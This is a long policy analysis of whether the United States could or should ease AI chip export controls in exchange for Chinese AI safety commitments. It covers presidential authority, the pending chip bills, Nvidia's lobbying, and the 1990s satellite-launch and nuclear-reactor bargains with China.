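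Three research assistants at Cai's centre came closer to linking the two subjects. In the Fudan University article, they call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. They still expect gradual, technical consultations rather than a sweeping relaxation of controls, and they think China is willing to discuss AI safety in the meantime. If they are right, continued controls would reduce Chinese officials' trust in the talks but not stop them from taking part.

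The Ministry of Commerce took a similar position in its statement of 20 October. It urged Washington to revoke its measures against Chinese AI companies and, in the same sentence, to "make good use of the China-U.S. AI dialogue mechanism". The ministry may want to use the dialogue to complain about restrictions, but it did not threaten to leave. Officials could be making different demands in private, as the anonymous account of the Geneva talks suggests, and experts who publish during a summit have reason to sound cooperative. Still, the experts' conditions are mostly about how the talks should work, and Washington could meet many of them without easing export controls.

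## Who in Washington can keep the controls off the table?

China wants concessions ranging from memory chips to a promise of no new restrictions, and an American president could grant most of them without a vote in Congress. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the law behind the chip controls, leaves nearly all the detail to the executive branch. Members of both parties are now trying to take back some of that discretion.

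### What the law allows a president to do

In the Act's *Statement of policy*, Congress says the government may restrict exports of goods that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of American security. The government may also restrict exports to advance American foreign policy significantly or to meet international obligations. In either case, it must consider the effect on the US economy and go no further than necessary.

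The foreign policy purpose gives a president the best legal argument for an exchange. He could say that a Chinese commitment on AI safety would serve American foreign policy better than the control he was giving up. The security purpose is harder to satisfy, because a Chinese developer's promise to test its models doesn't make a chip any less useful to the Chinese military. An official defending the exchange would have to argue either that the chips had little military value or that the promise was worth the added risk.

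Govinfo's *Authority of the President* puts the Secretary of Commerce in charge of carrying out the Act, in consultation with the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy. The Secretary keeps the lists of controlled goods and threatening foreign firms, sets licence requirements and exceptions to them, and attaches conditions to licences or revokes them. The Act also calls for a way to assess whether foreign companies already make enough of a comparable product to defeat the control. Bessent defended selling the H20 on roughly those grounds.

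Under these provisions, the executive must give Congress at least 30 days' notice only for certain licences for countries that the State Department has found to support terrorism, and China is not one of them. Opponents also have little recourse in court, because the Act exempts export control decisions from the procedural law that companies and states normally use to challenge federal rules.

The Act forbids the government to charge a fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. That is probably a second reason, besides the Constitution's ban on export taxes, why the administration collects its 25% on the H200 through a tariff. The fee ban wouldn't prevent an exchange for a safety commitment from the Chinese government, because the applicant would pay nothing. The power to attach conditions to licences might help, because BIS could approve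 sales only to Chinese developers that accepted certain safety tests.

The other departments could slow a president down. The relevant agencies must take part in licensing decisions, and removing a firm from the Entity List normally requires a unanimous vote of a committee that includes Commerce, State, Defense and Energy. But the officials involved all work for the president, and if they object to easing a control, he can order them to do it or replace them.

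### Opposition to easing, and opposition to talking

When Gina Raimondo, Biden's commerce secretary, visited Beijing in August 2023, Chinese officials asked her to reduce the controls on advanced technology. She refused, saying that the United States did not negotiate over national security. On the same trip, she agreed to a channel for American officials to explain how they enforced the controls. The Biden administration was thus willing to explain the controls but not to bargain over them, and it made the same distinction before the Geneva talks.

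Members of Congress from both parties defended that position after the Trump administration abandoned it. In July 2025 John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on competition with China, wrote to Lutnick opposing the H20 sales. The next month six Democratic senators, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, wrote to Trump opposing the deal for Nvidia and AMD to give the US government a share of their Chinese revenue.

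By December 2026 Republicans and Democrats were using almost the same language. On 3 December the Senate Banking Committee, which oversees export controls, questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chip smuggling. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said of advanced chips going to China "that door must be slammed shut", and told anyone looking for bipartisanship that they had found it, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026). Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, said she had not met an American of either party who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI against the United States.

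Opinion on the AI talks is much less uniform. After the May 2026 summit, Semafor asked three senators about the planned dialogue. None of them brought up chips, and their disagreement did not follow party lines. Andy Kim, a Democrat and former diplomat, was open to the dialogue but wanted details. James Lankford, a Republican, supported it because he thought the two leading AI powers needed some kind of international agreement. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, doubted that China was a trustworthy partner and expected the talks to lead to theft of intellectual property.

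Some Republicans who want the strictest controls see AI as a race in which any lead matters. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, gave an example in June, reported in *US is ‘superhero’, China ‘supervillain’ in global AI contest, American officials warn* (2026), from Senator Jim Banks's office. He argued that if an American model that finds security holes is six days ahead of its Chinese equivalent, Americans have six days to plug the holes, but if China is six days ahead, it has six days to exploit them. Someone who accepts this would demand a very large safety commitment in exchange for even a small shipment of chips. Cyberattacks are also one of the dangers the talks are supposed to reduce, so Mast and the negotiators disagree less about the threat than about whether Chinese promises can do anything about it.

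Bessent made a related argument two days before Mast spoke, saying that the Chinese were willing to discuss AI "because we are ahead, so we have to stay ahead". If he is right, easing the controls to get more out of the talks could weaken China's reason to talk. But the claim is hard to test. Chinese models had nearly caught up on benchmarks by October, and Beijing kept talking. That may be because America still has far more computing power, or because Beijing worries about the same risks.

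An administration that offered China chips in exchange for safety commitments could not count on support from the members of Congress who worry most about AI. Warren, perhaps the most telling case, backs all the main bills to tighten the controls, even though she told the December hearing that "we need to rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and so ought to be receptive to commitments that would slow Chinese developers too.

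Still, these politicians were reacting to sales, smuggling and trade deals. No administration has asked whether a verified Chinese safety commitment would justify easing a control, so none of them was addressing that question. Some might support easing one if the commitment were large and the concession small, but the members quoted here give little reason to expect that many would.

### Five bills

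Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, sponsored the GAIN AI Act in 2025, with Warren's support. It would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. The Senate included the measure in its version of that year's defence bill, which passed 77–20 in October, but negotiators dropped it from the final text in December. The administration approved H200 sales the same week. Since January 2026, BIS has applied a milder version of the idea by requiring a certification from H200 exporters.

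The GAIN AI Act would have let a president ease the controls as long as Americans did not want the chips. Banks's newer bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would go further by banning sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress would have 30 days to block a licence for other advanced chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved Mast's version of the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, less than a week after BIS relaxed its H200 rule.

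The ban would restrict a president much more than the 30-day review. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can overturn an executive decision only by passing a law. To block an H200 licence under the review, both houses would have to pass a resolution and, if the president vetoed it, override him with two-thirds majorities. Congress has a similar power over arms sales. In 2019 both houses voted to stop several sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, but Trump vetoed the resolutions and the Senate failed to override him.

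The review would still make a quiet exchange difficult. An administration that wanted to reward a Chinese safety commitment with better chips would have to defend the licences in public for a month. Chinese officials would be watching to see whether the deal survived, and might reasonably hold back their side of it until the month was over.

The Remote Access Security Act would bring remote access under the 2018 law, which covers the export, re-export and transfer of "items" but not the renting of a chip over the internet. BIS's remote-access rule works around this gap without closing it. The House passed the bill 369 to 22 in January 2026. By itself, the bill would give the president more power without requiring him to use it, so he could still offer China a lenient rule. The AI OVERWATCH Act now contains language on remote access, backed by the Republican senator Dave McCormick, that could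 leave the president less room to do so.

The Chip Security Act would make the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad. It would not prevent a president from easing the controls, and it might even make that easier to defend, since officials would have a better idea of where the chips were.

The MATCH Act, the bill on allies' chipmaking machines that Beijing has criticized, would mainly affect ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron. An earlier version banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China. Negotiators have since softened the ban, and Faisal reports that the current version allows servicing with American permission. Chip factories need regular maintenance and spare parts, so a president who controlled the permits would have something valuable to offer or withhold each year in a bargain with Beijing,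 which a flat ban would not have given him.

### The defence bill for 2027

Congress has passed a National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) every year for more than half a century, and members attach other measures to it because it is almost certain to become law. In July 2026 Banks got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's version for fiscal 2027, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Chow (2026) reported the same month, in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, that lawmakers were moving three export control measures into the bill, which Beijing immediately objected to.

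The House passed its own version that month by 216 votes to 212, largely on party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The chip measures seem to have wider support than the defense bill that contains them, judging by the lopsided votes on AI OVERWATCH and remote access earlier in the year.

Scott had been the main obstacle in the Senate, because his committee oversees export controls. On 3 December he backed the measures for the first time, and Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico calling this "a significant endorsement". House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include the AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts, and Faisal reports that Scott's was the last approval needed. As of 4 December the three bills were close to becoming law, but Congress had not passed them. The GAIN AI Act had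 also seemed to have good prospects a year earlier.

Trump could veto the defence bill over the chip measures, but he would also be vetoing the military's budget plans for the year. In December 2020 he vetoed that year's defence bill over unrelated provisions, and Congress overrode him by 322 votes to 87 in the House and 81 to 13 in the Senate, the only override of his first term. A president who wants to keep Blackwell chips available as a bargaining item would do better to get the ban removed before the final vote, as happened to the GAIN AI Act.

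If the measures are dropped, they will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. The midterm elections of November 2026 probably matter less for these measures than for most AI legislation, since the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat on the Senate committee support the same three bills. Warren has promised to fight for "aggressive action" on AI in the new Congress. That could bring more rules for American developers, but nothing she has said about chips suggests she would relax the controls on China in return for similar rules there.

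### Nvidia's lobbying

Nvidia had the White House's support when it lobbied against the GAIN AI Act in 2025. At the December 2026 hearing, Banks told Huang that the company had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and asked why Huang now said he supported it. In *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, Mills (2026) had reported in September that both companies were pressing the administration to remove or soften the chip provisions in the new defence bill. Warren wanted Trump to confirm that Huang would not be at the negotiating table.

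In the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), submitted to the committee, Huang wrote that the world's AI should run on American technology and that America should get the most advanced chips first and in the largest numbers. The GAIN AI Act would have required something close to the second principle. Huang also wrote that the government sets policy and that Nvidia's job is to comply. On 30 November, the company said it would require many of its cloud customers abroad to install software that can track its processors, which anticipates part of the Chip Security Act.

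The chip industry is an odd ally for anyone who wants to trade chips for safety commitments, because Nvidia wants the controls eased whatever China offers in return. It gains nothing if Washington withholds a licence to extract a commitment on testing. Its lobbying makes Washington more likely to ease the controls but less likely to strike a bargain over them, which is roughly what happened with the H200 decision.

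Nvidia has also lost influence in Congress. Senators from both parties questioned Huang about smuggling, Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer suspected of diverting chips to China, and his undisclosed relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China but said the company had complied with the rules, according to Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*. Some of the enthusiasm for the bills may fade with the scandal, but lawmakers had already put them into the defence bill four months before it broke.

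Huang still has the president's backing. He told senators that Trump had phoned him twice while Huang was briefly away from his job, and that Vice President JD Vance had offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board about Huang's return.

### Bessent against Lutnick

Administration officials disagree about how strictly to apply the controls. Citing unnamed sources, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Bessent asked Lutnick in the White House Situation Room on 5 November 2026, two days after the midterms, why Megaspeed was not on the Entity List. Lutnick reportedly said he would look into it. A Commerce Department spokesperson denied that the conversation took place.

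The same sources said that other officials had been pressing Lutnick to act against Megaspeed since the autumn of 2025, and that he had resisted because he feared escalating the trade war with China. Curi and Caputo also checked the official record and found that the department had not added any companies to the Entity List in more than a year. That finding doesn't depend on anonymous sources, though it has more than one possible explanation, including the trade truce.

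*Bessent puts Megaspeed heat on Lutnick* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Bessent was asked publicly about Megaspeed a week after the meeting, he replied that "Commerce has the pen". Commerce does have formal authority over the controls, but the Treasury contributed to the remote-access rule that BIS issued days later, so it apparently has some influence over them too.

Trump did not take sides. The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump aides Bessent, Lutnick clash over chip exports* reports that he said he understood both positions, and that if the government acted, "you could have a blow-up with China". His remark makes it more believable that Washington was holding back enforcement to protect relations with China, whatever Lutnick's own reasons were.

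Bessent and Lutnick both defended the H20 bargain in 2025, so it would be wrong to treat Bessent as the official who wants ever tighter controls and Lutnick as the one who wants to trade them. PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026) reports that Bessent, on his return from Asia in November 2026, said "the proper chip restrictions are in place" and no more were needed. Congress was preparing to add restrictions at the time. Bessent seems to want firm enforcement of the present rules and freedom to decide on future ones himself, as one would expect of the official who negotiates with He Lifeng.

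As Lutnick's reported inaction suggests, an administration can also ease controls by not acting, and Congress can hardly stop it. The administration can leave a suspicious firm off the Entity List or let an investigation lapse. The AI OVERWATCH Act's 30-day review would not apply, because there would be no new rule or licence. Beijing might value such restraint, but it would be a poor exchange for a safety commitment, because neither side could show that the other had delivered anything. Congress can expose the inaction afterwards, and the Senate committee has authorized a subpoena for Lutnick in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

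### What a president could still offer

The table compares a president's power over the main concessions under current law with what it would be if Congress passed the three bills as Faisal describes them.

| Concession to China | Current law | With the three bills |
|---|---|---|
| More H200s, or easier terms | President alone | President, after a 30-day review that Congress could turn into a fight |
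| Blackwell chips | President alone | Forbidden for at least 18 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | President alone | Apparently unchanged |
| A looser remote-access rule | President alone | Probably narrower, depending on the final wording |
| The most advanced lithography machines | President, with the Dutch government | Restricted by law |
| Servicing of older chipmaking tools | President, with allied governments | Possible with US permission |
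| Removing firms from the Entity List | President, through the interagency committee | Unchanged |
| No new controls | President can promise only for his own administration | The same |

If the bills became law in December 2026, the ban on Blackwell sales would last until at least June 2028, well over a year after the current trade truce ends and about seven months before Trump leaves office. By the time the ban ended, Blackwell would be an older generation of chip and worth less to China, though a president might also find it easier to allow sales.

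High-bandwidth memory is an exception. None of the three bills seems to stop the president from relaxing controls on it, though it may be worth more to Beijing than any likely quota of finished chips. Having just legislated against Blackwell sales, Congress would probably respond with another bill, but passing it would take time and perhaps a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. Chinese firms could stockpile memory in the meantime.

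A promise of no new controls would not require the United States to give up any chips, and it may now be what Beijing wants most. But only Congress could make the promise reliable, and Congress is about to add controls. Trump could tell Xi that BIS would issue no more restrictions in 2027, but he could not promise that the MATCH Act would fail, and Chinese officials who read the American press would know that.

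A president's successor can cancel any concession the president makes alone. A treaty would last longer, but it needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, or 67 votes if every member takes part. China would therefore have to allow for the chance that a relaxation ended in January 2029, and would have reason to prefer hardware it could install at once over access that Washington could later cut off. Congress is trying hardest to forbid these hardware concessions.

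## Has the US traded technology for Chinese security promises before?

During the 1990s two administrations let China launch American-built satellites, partly to persuade it to stop selling missiles to countries such as Pakistan. In 1998 Congress took that bargain largely out of the president's hands by passing a law that made the launches much harder to approve. Earlier that year the Clinton administration had cleared the way for American companies to sell China nuclear reactors, after Beijing promised to end its nuclear cooperation with Iran. These are probably the closest precedents for trading access to chips for commitments on AI safety, because Washington relaxed restrictions on valuable technology and China made promises about dangerous technology.

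### Satellite launches as a "carrot"

China's state rocket company, China Great Wall Industry Corporation, launched its first foreign satellite in April 1990. Many potential customers had satellites that were American or contained American parts, so the company needed the US government's permission to do much business. One launch could be worth $40 million to $100 million, according to the Arms Control Association, an American research group.

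The Reagan administration first agreed in 1988 to let Chinese rockets launch US satellites. After China's violent crackdown on the Tiananmen Square protests in 1989, Congress suspended satellite exports, arms sales and nuclear cooperation with China, but allowed the president to waive the suspension in the national interest. George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton issued 13 waivers for 20 satellite projects, according to Kan (2003), in *China*, a report for members of Congress. Other laws required sanctions on foreign companies that spread missile technology, and those sanctions could also block satellite exports. The president could therefore use both the waivers and the missile sanctions to control whether launches went ahead.

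John Holum, who ran arms control at the State Department, told a Senate subcommittee that three administrations had used launches "judiciously as a 'carrot'" to get China to enforce stricter standards (Holum (1998), in *Testimony of the Honorable John D. Holum*). The standards were those of the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), voluntary guidelines that a group of supplier countries adopted in 1987. China was not a member. The guidelines mainly restrict missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres, roughly what a simple nuclear weapon requires.

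### Four attempts at a missile bargain

In June 1991 the Bush administration sanctioned Great Wall and another Chinese company for sending Pakistan technology related to the M-11, a short-range ballistic missile. The sanctions stopped exports of satellites for launch, fast computers and missile technology. In February 1992 China's foreign ministry said China would follow the MTCR guidelines once Washington lifted the sanctions, and Bush waived them in March. That November China delivered 34 M-11s to Pakistan, according to *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015). Bush had angered Beijing in September by agreeing to sell F-16 fighters to Taiwan, but Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before then.

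Clinton imposed new sanctions in August 1993, this time on 11 Chinese companies and organisations. American satellite makers lobbied against them, and the State and Commerce Departments disagreed about whether the sanctions covered satellites. In January 1994 the administration exempted commercial communications satellites. Great Wall regained much of its potential business nine months before China promised anything in return. Similarly, Washington later released the H200 without asking for anything on AI.

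The two governments settled the dispute in a joint statement on 4 October 1994. The United States would lift the remaining sanctions, and China would not export ground-to-ground missiles above the MTCR limits. An American fact sheet on the statement, republished by the Federation of American Scientists, called this a global ban, stricter than the MTCR guidelines, which set only a "strong presumption of denial". China also accepted that the limits applied to a missile's "inherent capability". A missile advertised as carrying 800 kilograms for 280 kilometres, for example, would still be covered if it could carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres.

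This promise seems to have held for several years. Holum testified in June 1998 that the United States had no evidence that China had broken its basic 1994 commitment. But the commitment covered complete missiles. Holum said China took a narrower view than the United States of what the guidelines meant for components and technology, which can help a country learn to build its own missiles.

In March 1998 the Clinton administration tried to close that gap. According to a leaked White House memo summarised by the Arms Control Association, Washington wanted China to set up effective missile export controls, stop exporting restricted items to countries outside the MTCR, and end all cooperation with Iran's ground-to-ground missile programmes. In return, Washington would support China's entry into the MTCR, conclude a space cooperation agreement, issue a blanket waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions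 on satellite launches, and raise the quota of satellites China could launch. A 1995 agreement had limited China to 11 new satellites for geostationary orbit, the high orbit that most communications satellites then used.

China refused to join the MTCR at a summit in Beijing that June, saying it was "actively studying" the idea. According to a press report that Kan cites, China had instead asked the United States to promise not to sell missile defences to Taiwan, in exchange for an end to Chinese missile sales to Iran. The offer of more launches had also become less believable, because the House of Representatives had voted 364 to 54 in May to ban all satellite exports to China.

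In the last bargain, on 21 November 2000, China said it had no intention of helping any country "in any way" to develop missiles that could deliver nuclear weapons, and promised to publish a comprehensive list of missile-related goods it would control. In exchange, Washington would not punish China for past transfers to Pakistan and Iran, and would again process applications to launch American satellites on Chinese rockets (Scoblic 2000, *China Issues Missile Export Pledge; U.S. Says It Will Waive Sanctions*). The State Department also offered talks on extending the 1995 launch agreement. Processing an application did not guarantee approval, so China escaped punishment for the past transfers but gained only a chance of new launch business.

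Within months the Washington Times reported that a Chinese company had sent Pakistan 12 shipments of missile components. In September 2001 the George W. Bush administration sanctioned the China Metallurgical Equipment Corporation for transfers to Pakistan. Under US law, the sanctions also covered all the Chinese government's work on missiles, space and electronics, so they blocked satellite exports to China for two years.

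The dispute was partly about contracts that Chinese companies had signed before November 2000. The Bush administration wanted China to deal with these contracts before the US lifted its sanctions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., China Continue Missile Proliferation Talks*. Talks in October 2001 made no progress, and the State Department's spokesman said Washington was "disappointed" that China could not give "authoritative assurances" that it was fully carrying out the deal (Arms Control Association, 2001). China published the promised export rules in August 2002, but Bush kept the sanctions. New sanctions against the arms company NORINCO in 2003 blocked satellites for two more years.

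### Reactors and the promise on Iran

American companies can sell reactors only to countries that have a nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States. China signed one in 1985, but Congress would not let it take effect until the president certified that China would use American nuclear technology only for peaceful purposes and was no longer helping any state to acquire nuclear weapons, according to the Arms Control Association (1998). Congress added more conditions after Tiananmen. Almost 13 years passed between the agreement's submission to Congress and its implementation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-China Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2015).

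China met the conditions in stages. In May 1996 it promised to stop helping nuclear facilities that were not under international inspection, which mainly concerned its work in Pakistan. In September 1997 it issued rules on nuclear exports, and in October it joined a committee of nuclear supplier countries. At a summit in Washington later that month, it agreed in writing to start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran. According to the Arms Control Association's *Following Summit, Clinton Looks To Activate Sino-U.S. Nuclear Accord*, it would finish two existing projects, one of them a small research reactor, and then stop. Holum said the prospect of American civil nuclear cooperation had "unquestionably" been part of China's motive for its recent steps.

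Clinton signed the certifications on 12 January 1998, as he told Congress in his *Letter to Congressional Leaders on the China-United States Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (1998). Congress had a period to object but let the agreement take effect in March. The law's conditions covered only China's nuclear conduct, an American official explained in Iran Watch's *Background Briefing on Nuclear Cooperation*. Clinton signed even though the US had sanctioned seven Chinese companies and individuals in May 1997 for helping Iran's chemical weapons programme.

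The certification allowed reactor sales without committing Washington to any particular one. Robert Einhorn, Holum's colleague at the State Department, told a House committee that if China broke its word, the government could refuse new licences "and even revoke previously-approved licenses" (Einhorn (1998), in *Einhorn Statement on Nuclear Cooperation with China*). That leverage lasted for years, because the American company Westinghouse did not contract to sell China its first reactors until 2007. Westinghouse also agreed to hand over the technology for the four reactors, which cost about $8 billion, and by 2015 Chinese engineers had developed a larger version of the design. Washington could not take back what they had learned, though it could still refuse to license fuel or parts.

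China's promise on Iran held better for large projects than for small shipments. China built no power reactors in Iran. But in February 2001 American intelligence dropped an earlier statement that the pledge appeared to be holding, and in 2003 the director of central intelligence, George Tenet, warned that Chinese firms "may be backing away" from it. Kan describes later cases of Chinese companies supplying Iran with special metals, or valves and gauges useful for enriching uranium. Tenet blamed firms rather than the government, and intelligence officials believed some Chinese suppliers acted without Beijing's knowledge. But Beijing had promised that the cooperation would end, and Washington was relying partly on Beijing to enforce that promise.

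American officials continued to report contacts between Chinese organisations and Pakistan's nuclear weapons programme after 1996. In 2004, China also agreed to build a second power reactor in Pakistan. The sale was consistent with the 1996 promise because the reactor would be under inspection. It would normally have conflicted with the stricter rules of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but China signed the contract just before the group admitted it.

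### How the satellite bargain ended

On 15 February 1996 a Chinese rocket exploded after liftoff, destroying a satellite made by the American company Loral and killing at least six people in a nearby village. China blamed a faulty solder joint in the guidance system. Insurers wanted outside confirmation, so Loral organised a review with other companies, including the American satellite maker Hughes. The review's secretary faxed its report to China before the US government had cleared it.

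The report mattered because satellite rockets and long-range missiles have much in common. The CIA compared 11 categories of technology and found that six were the same in both, including engines and propellants. Four were similar, and only the warhead was unique to missiles. The companies might have helped Chinese engineers build more reliable missiles by showing them how American specialists diagnosed a failure.

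In April 1998 the New York Times revealed a criminal investigation of Loral and Hughes. It also reported that Clinton had approved the export of another Loral satellite two months earlier, even though the Justice Department feared this would undermine the case. Loral's chairman had been the Democratic Party's largest individual donor in 1996. In June the House voted 409 to 10 to set up a committee of inquiry under Christopher Cox, a California Republican. The Cox committee also looked into the suspected theft of American nuclear weapon designs, and it unanimously approved a classified report in December. The public version, released in May 1999, concluded that Loral and Hughes had broken export laws and given China information useful for future missiles.

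The military value of that information is disputed. Admiral Joseph Prueher, then commander of American forces in the Pacific, said it had improved China's missiles "only incrementally". The Senate Intelligence Committee found no evidence of American technology in the long-range missiles China had already deployed, though the committee thought the information could help improve present and future ones. Loral later settled the government's civil case for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing settled theirs for $32 million, according to Kan. The Justice Department brought no criminal charges.

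Before the committee finished, Congress put new satellite rules into the annual defence bill, as sponsors of the current chip bills are trying to do with theirs. Clinton signed it in October 1998 but said he "strongly opposed" the satellite rules. They put commercial satellites back on the munitions list, the State Department's list of military goods, from March 1999. Clinton had moved them to the Commerce Department's control in 1996. The president also had to send Congress a detailed justification for each waiver of the Tiananmen sanctions, covering 13 security and economic subjects. Congress advised him against a blanket waiver, which his officials had offered China seven months before he signed the bill.

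Negotiators had dropped the House's ban on the launches from the law, so a president could still approve a satellite, but he would have to defend the decision to a suspicious Congress. Clinton issued the last waiver in February 1998, before the law passed, and a year later his administration refused to let Hughes export a $450 million satellite that the Chinese military might have used. China carried out four commercial launches in 1998, one in 1999 and none in the following three years. In the defence bill for 2013, Congress loosened the satellite rules for other countries but kept a prohibition on transfers to China.

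By November 2000, therefore, American negotiators were offering a chance of launches that they were no longer sure they could deliver. China's new transfers to Pakistan then further strengthened the case against the launches. Each government could reasonably say the other had not kept its side of the bargain.

### Which promises could Washington check?

China's promises differed in how specific they were and how visible a breach would be.

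| Promise | How easily could outsiders check it? | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1994: export no complete missiles above the MTCR limits | Fairly easily, since missiles are large and the limits are numbers | American officials knew of no breach by mid-1998 |
| 1996: give no help to uninspected nuclear facilities | Partly, since some help consists of advice | Contacts with Pakistan's weapons programme continued |
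| 1997: start no new nuclear cooperation with Iran | Easily for reactors, poorly for parts | China built no power reactors, but Chinese firms sold useful equipment |
| 2000: give no help with nuclear-capable missiles | Poorly, since parts and expertise are easy to hide | Washington found new transfers to Pakistan within a year |
| 2000: publish missile export controls | Very easily | China published them 21 months later |

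A government that values an agreement has an incentive to overlook breaches of it, even when it can see them. The Clinton administration took until 2000 to determine officially that China had sent Pakistan complete M-11 missiles in 1992. According to the Arms Control Association, the administration had been reluctant to impose the sanctions that a formal finding would trigger, because it feared disrupting what it saw as an improving Chinese record.

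It is also hard to tell how much of China's restraint was due to US offers of technology. China often acted just before a summit. For example, it issued its nuclear export rules the month before Jiang Zemin visited Washington in 1997, and its missile rules two months before he visited Bush in Texas in 2002. Beijing may have cared more about good relations with Washington than about launches or reactors.

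### Why chips are harder to trade than launches

China gained relatively little from launching a foreign satellite. Great Wall earned a fee, but the satellite went into orbit under its owner's control. The United States licensed each satellite separately, capped the number of launches and set rules on the prices China could charge. Under a safeguards agreement, American monitors could oversee the preparations, and engineers could share only the data needed to fit the satellite to the rocket. Washington could end the benefit by refusing the next licence, as it did several times.

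This protection was imperfect because China could keep any expertise its engineers picked up, as the Loral case showed. Presidents also increasingly approved satellites for China's own use. Those gave China a lasting benefit, and the American military worried that China's military would use them in wartime.

A sale of AI chips is more like those exceptions than like an ordinary launch. With satellites, the US tried to keep the sensitive technology away from Chinese engineers, but a buyer of H200s gets to keep the sensitive technology itself. If China later broke a safety promise, the US could refuse to sell more chips, but the ones already in Chinese data centres would go on working. The US would still have some leverage, because chips become outdated quickly and Chinese developers would want newer ones. Renting out computing power is closer to a launch because the provider can cut off access,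 but the Chinese company would keep any model it had already trained.

The missile sanctions also had a different purpose from the chip controls. Washington imposed the sanctions because China had exported missile technology, so a Chinese promise to stop was a natural reason to lift them. A promise to test AI models carefully would not remove the reason for the chip controls in the same way.

China would probably be giving up more, too. In the 1990s it was giving up sales to Pakistan and Iran, which mattered to its arms makers and its diplomacy but not much to its economy. Limits on its AI developers would affect an industry its leaders consider central to the country's future. The prospect of more launches was not enough to bring China into the MTCR in 1998, and Beijing would presumably want more for a promise that constrained companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek.

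The reactor agreement may be a more useful model than the satellite bargain for dealing with Congress. Congress wrote its conditions for the reactor agreement into law in 1985, the president certified in 1998 that China had met them, and Congress let the agreement take effect. The satellite bargain depended much more on waivers that presidents issued one at a time, and Congress tightened the rules once it stopped trusting how Clinton used them.

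## Should the US trade chips for safety commitments?

Few American specialists on AI and China want to offer Beijing looser chip controls in return for safety commitments. Some opponents of the idea think the controls are too valuable to give up, while others think bargaining would spoil the talks. The debate intensified in May 2026, when the press reported that Trump and Xi might start a dialogue on AI. Domino Theory, an online publication, found experts split between those who thought safety talks required firm or tighter controls and those who thought the talks required looser ones.

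### Linkage as leverage and as exchange

Scholars of international negotiation have studied such trades for decades. *An economic theory of mutually advantageous issue linkages in international negotiations* (Tollison and Willett, 1979) distinguishes two motives for linking issues. A government with a strong position on one issue may use it to extract concessions on another, which Tollison and Willett thought explained most of the well-publicized proposals of their day. Two governments can also link issues because, as in trade between two people, each values what it would get more than what it would give up.

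Suppose a safety commitment would benefit the United States more than it would harm China, but China refuses because it gains nothing. The United States could then offer looser chip controls in exchange. Both countries can gain from this trade even if every chip helps China exactly as much as it hurts the United States, as long as the chips' total benefit to China falls between the commitment's harm to China and its benefit to the United States.

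*Negotiation arithmetic* (Sebenius, 1983) examines what happens when negotiators add or remove issues. Adding one can create a zone of possible agreement, meaning a range of terms that both sides prefer to no deal. It can also shrink or eliminate that zone. For example, two governments might both want a hotline for AI incidents. If they package it with a chip quota and either government rejects the quota, they lose the hotline too. In their account of this early work, *Endogenous Strategic Issue Linkage in International Negotiations*, Carraro and Marchiori (2004) note that linkage also makes negotiating more burdensome.

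### Have the controls failed?

Sebastian Mallaby, a financial journalist and fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, comes closest to recommending the trade. He supported the controls in 2023, but told The Wire China (2026) that a book tour in China had helped change his mind. Researchers and executives there brought up AI safety before he did, although his friends from the Biden administration had led him to expect the opposite. He thinks the controls have slowed China "a bit" but that its developers are only about six months behind.

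Mallaby worries more about open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. Users can strip out the safeguards, and the developer can't switch the model off if someone uses it for a cyberattack. He argues that if a Chinese company published an open-weight equivalent of Claude Mythos, criminals and terrorists would certainly get hold of it. He wants both governments to review powerful models before release, roughly as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and to stop companies publishing the weights. Other countries would have to accept this, because none of them can build advanced AI without American or Chinese technology.

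He would consider "the sweetener of removing or loosening the chip controls" to get such a pact. He would not lift the controls unilaterally, and he thinks talks could begin while they are in place.

Mallaby acknowledges that his evidence is thin. He had about 30 conversations in eight days, and his book's translator warned him that the Communist Party had little interest in anything but going faster. The trip is good evidence that some influential people in China care about AI safety, but much weaker evidence that Beijing would sign a pact.

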